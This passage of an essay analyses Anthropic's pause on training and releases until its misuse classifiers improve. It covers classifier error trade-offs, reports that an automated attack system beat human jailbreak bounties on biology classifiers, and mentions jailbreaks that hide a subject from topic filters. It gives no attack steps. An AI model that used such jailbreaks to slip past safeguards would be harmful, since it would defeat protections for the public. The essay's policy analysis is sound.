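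The essay also announced a delay to training, which Lotz (2026) covers in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is to last at least six weeks, and Anthropic may extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The pause on releases has no set end date and is to last until the classifiers improve.

A classifier that meets the standard for one model can fall short of it for a more capable one. If a new model's harmful answers would be twice as useful to an attacker as the old model's, the filter has to let through half as many to keep the expected harm from a given number of attempts the same. The imaginary bell-curve filter from earlier misses about 9% of harmful answers when it blocks 1% of harmless ones. Lowering its threshold until it misses only 4.5% would make it block about 2.4% of harmless answers. A developer who won't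 accept that has to build a better classifier first or leave the model unreleased.

Attacks had also become faster. In October, Anthropic reported that an automated system had needed 24 to 48 hours to match or beat the best human submissions from months of bounties for attacks on its biology classifiers. Amodei doesn't give this as the reason for the pause, but a company with that result would have good reason to doubt a classifier that had withstood only human attacks. Outsiders may find further weaknesses. Mowshowitz reads the Risk Report as showing that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

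In June, Anthropic had dealt with an imprecise classifier by making it very broad. Broad blocking reduces the need to distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker, because both get the weaker model. Like OpenAI's topic filter, it is still vulnerable to jailbreaks that hide the subject. In other fields, it may also block too much legitimate work. A filter that stopped nearly all programming to prevent hacking would remove one of the main reasons to buy the model. The passage on the pause omits both the field in which the classifiers fell short and their error rate, so readers can't tell which of these problems Anthropic faced.

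For the same reason, they can't tell what would end the pause. Anthropic sets the standard and judges whether its own classifiers meet it, and it loses sales every month it waits. Some outsiders may be able to check its judgment, since Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Amodei also proposes legislation under which a federal centre could decide when a company must stop training until its safeguards catch up.

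Before the pause, Mowshowitz expected companies to find a way around a safety threshold if crossing it seemed harmless, and to hold back an obviously dangerous model even if it was technically within the rules. The pause fits the second prediction. But Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will easily find reasons to make an exception.
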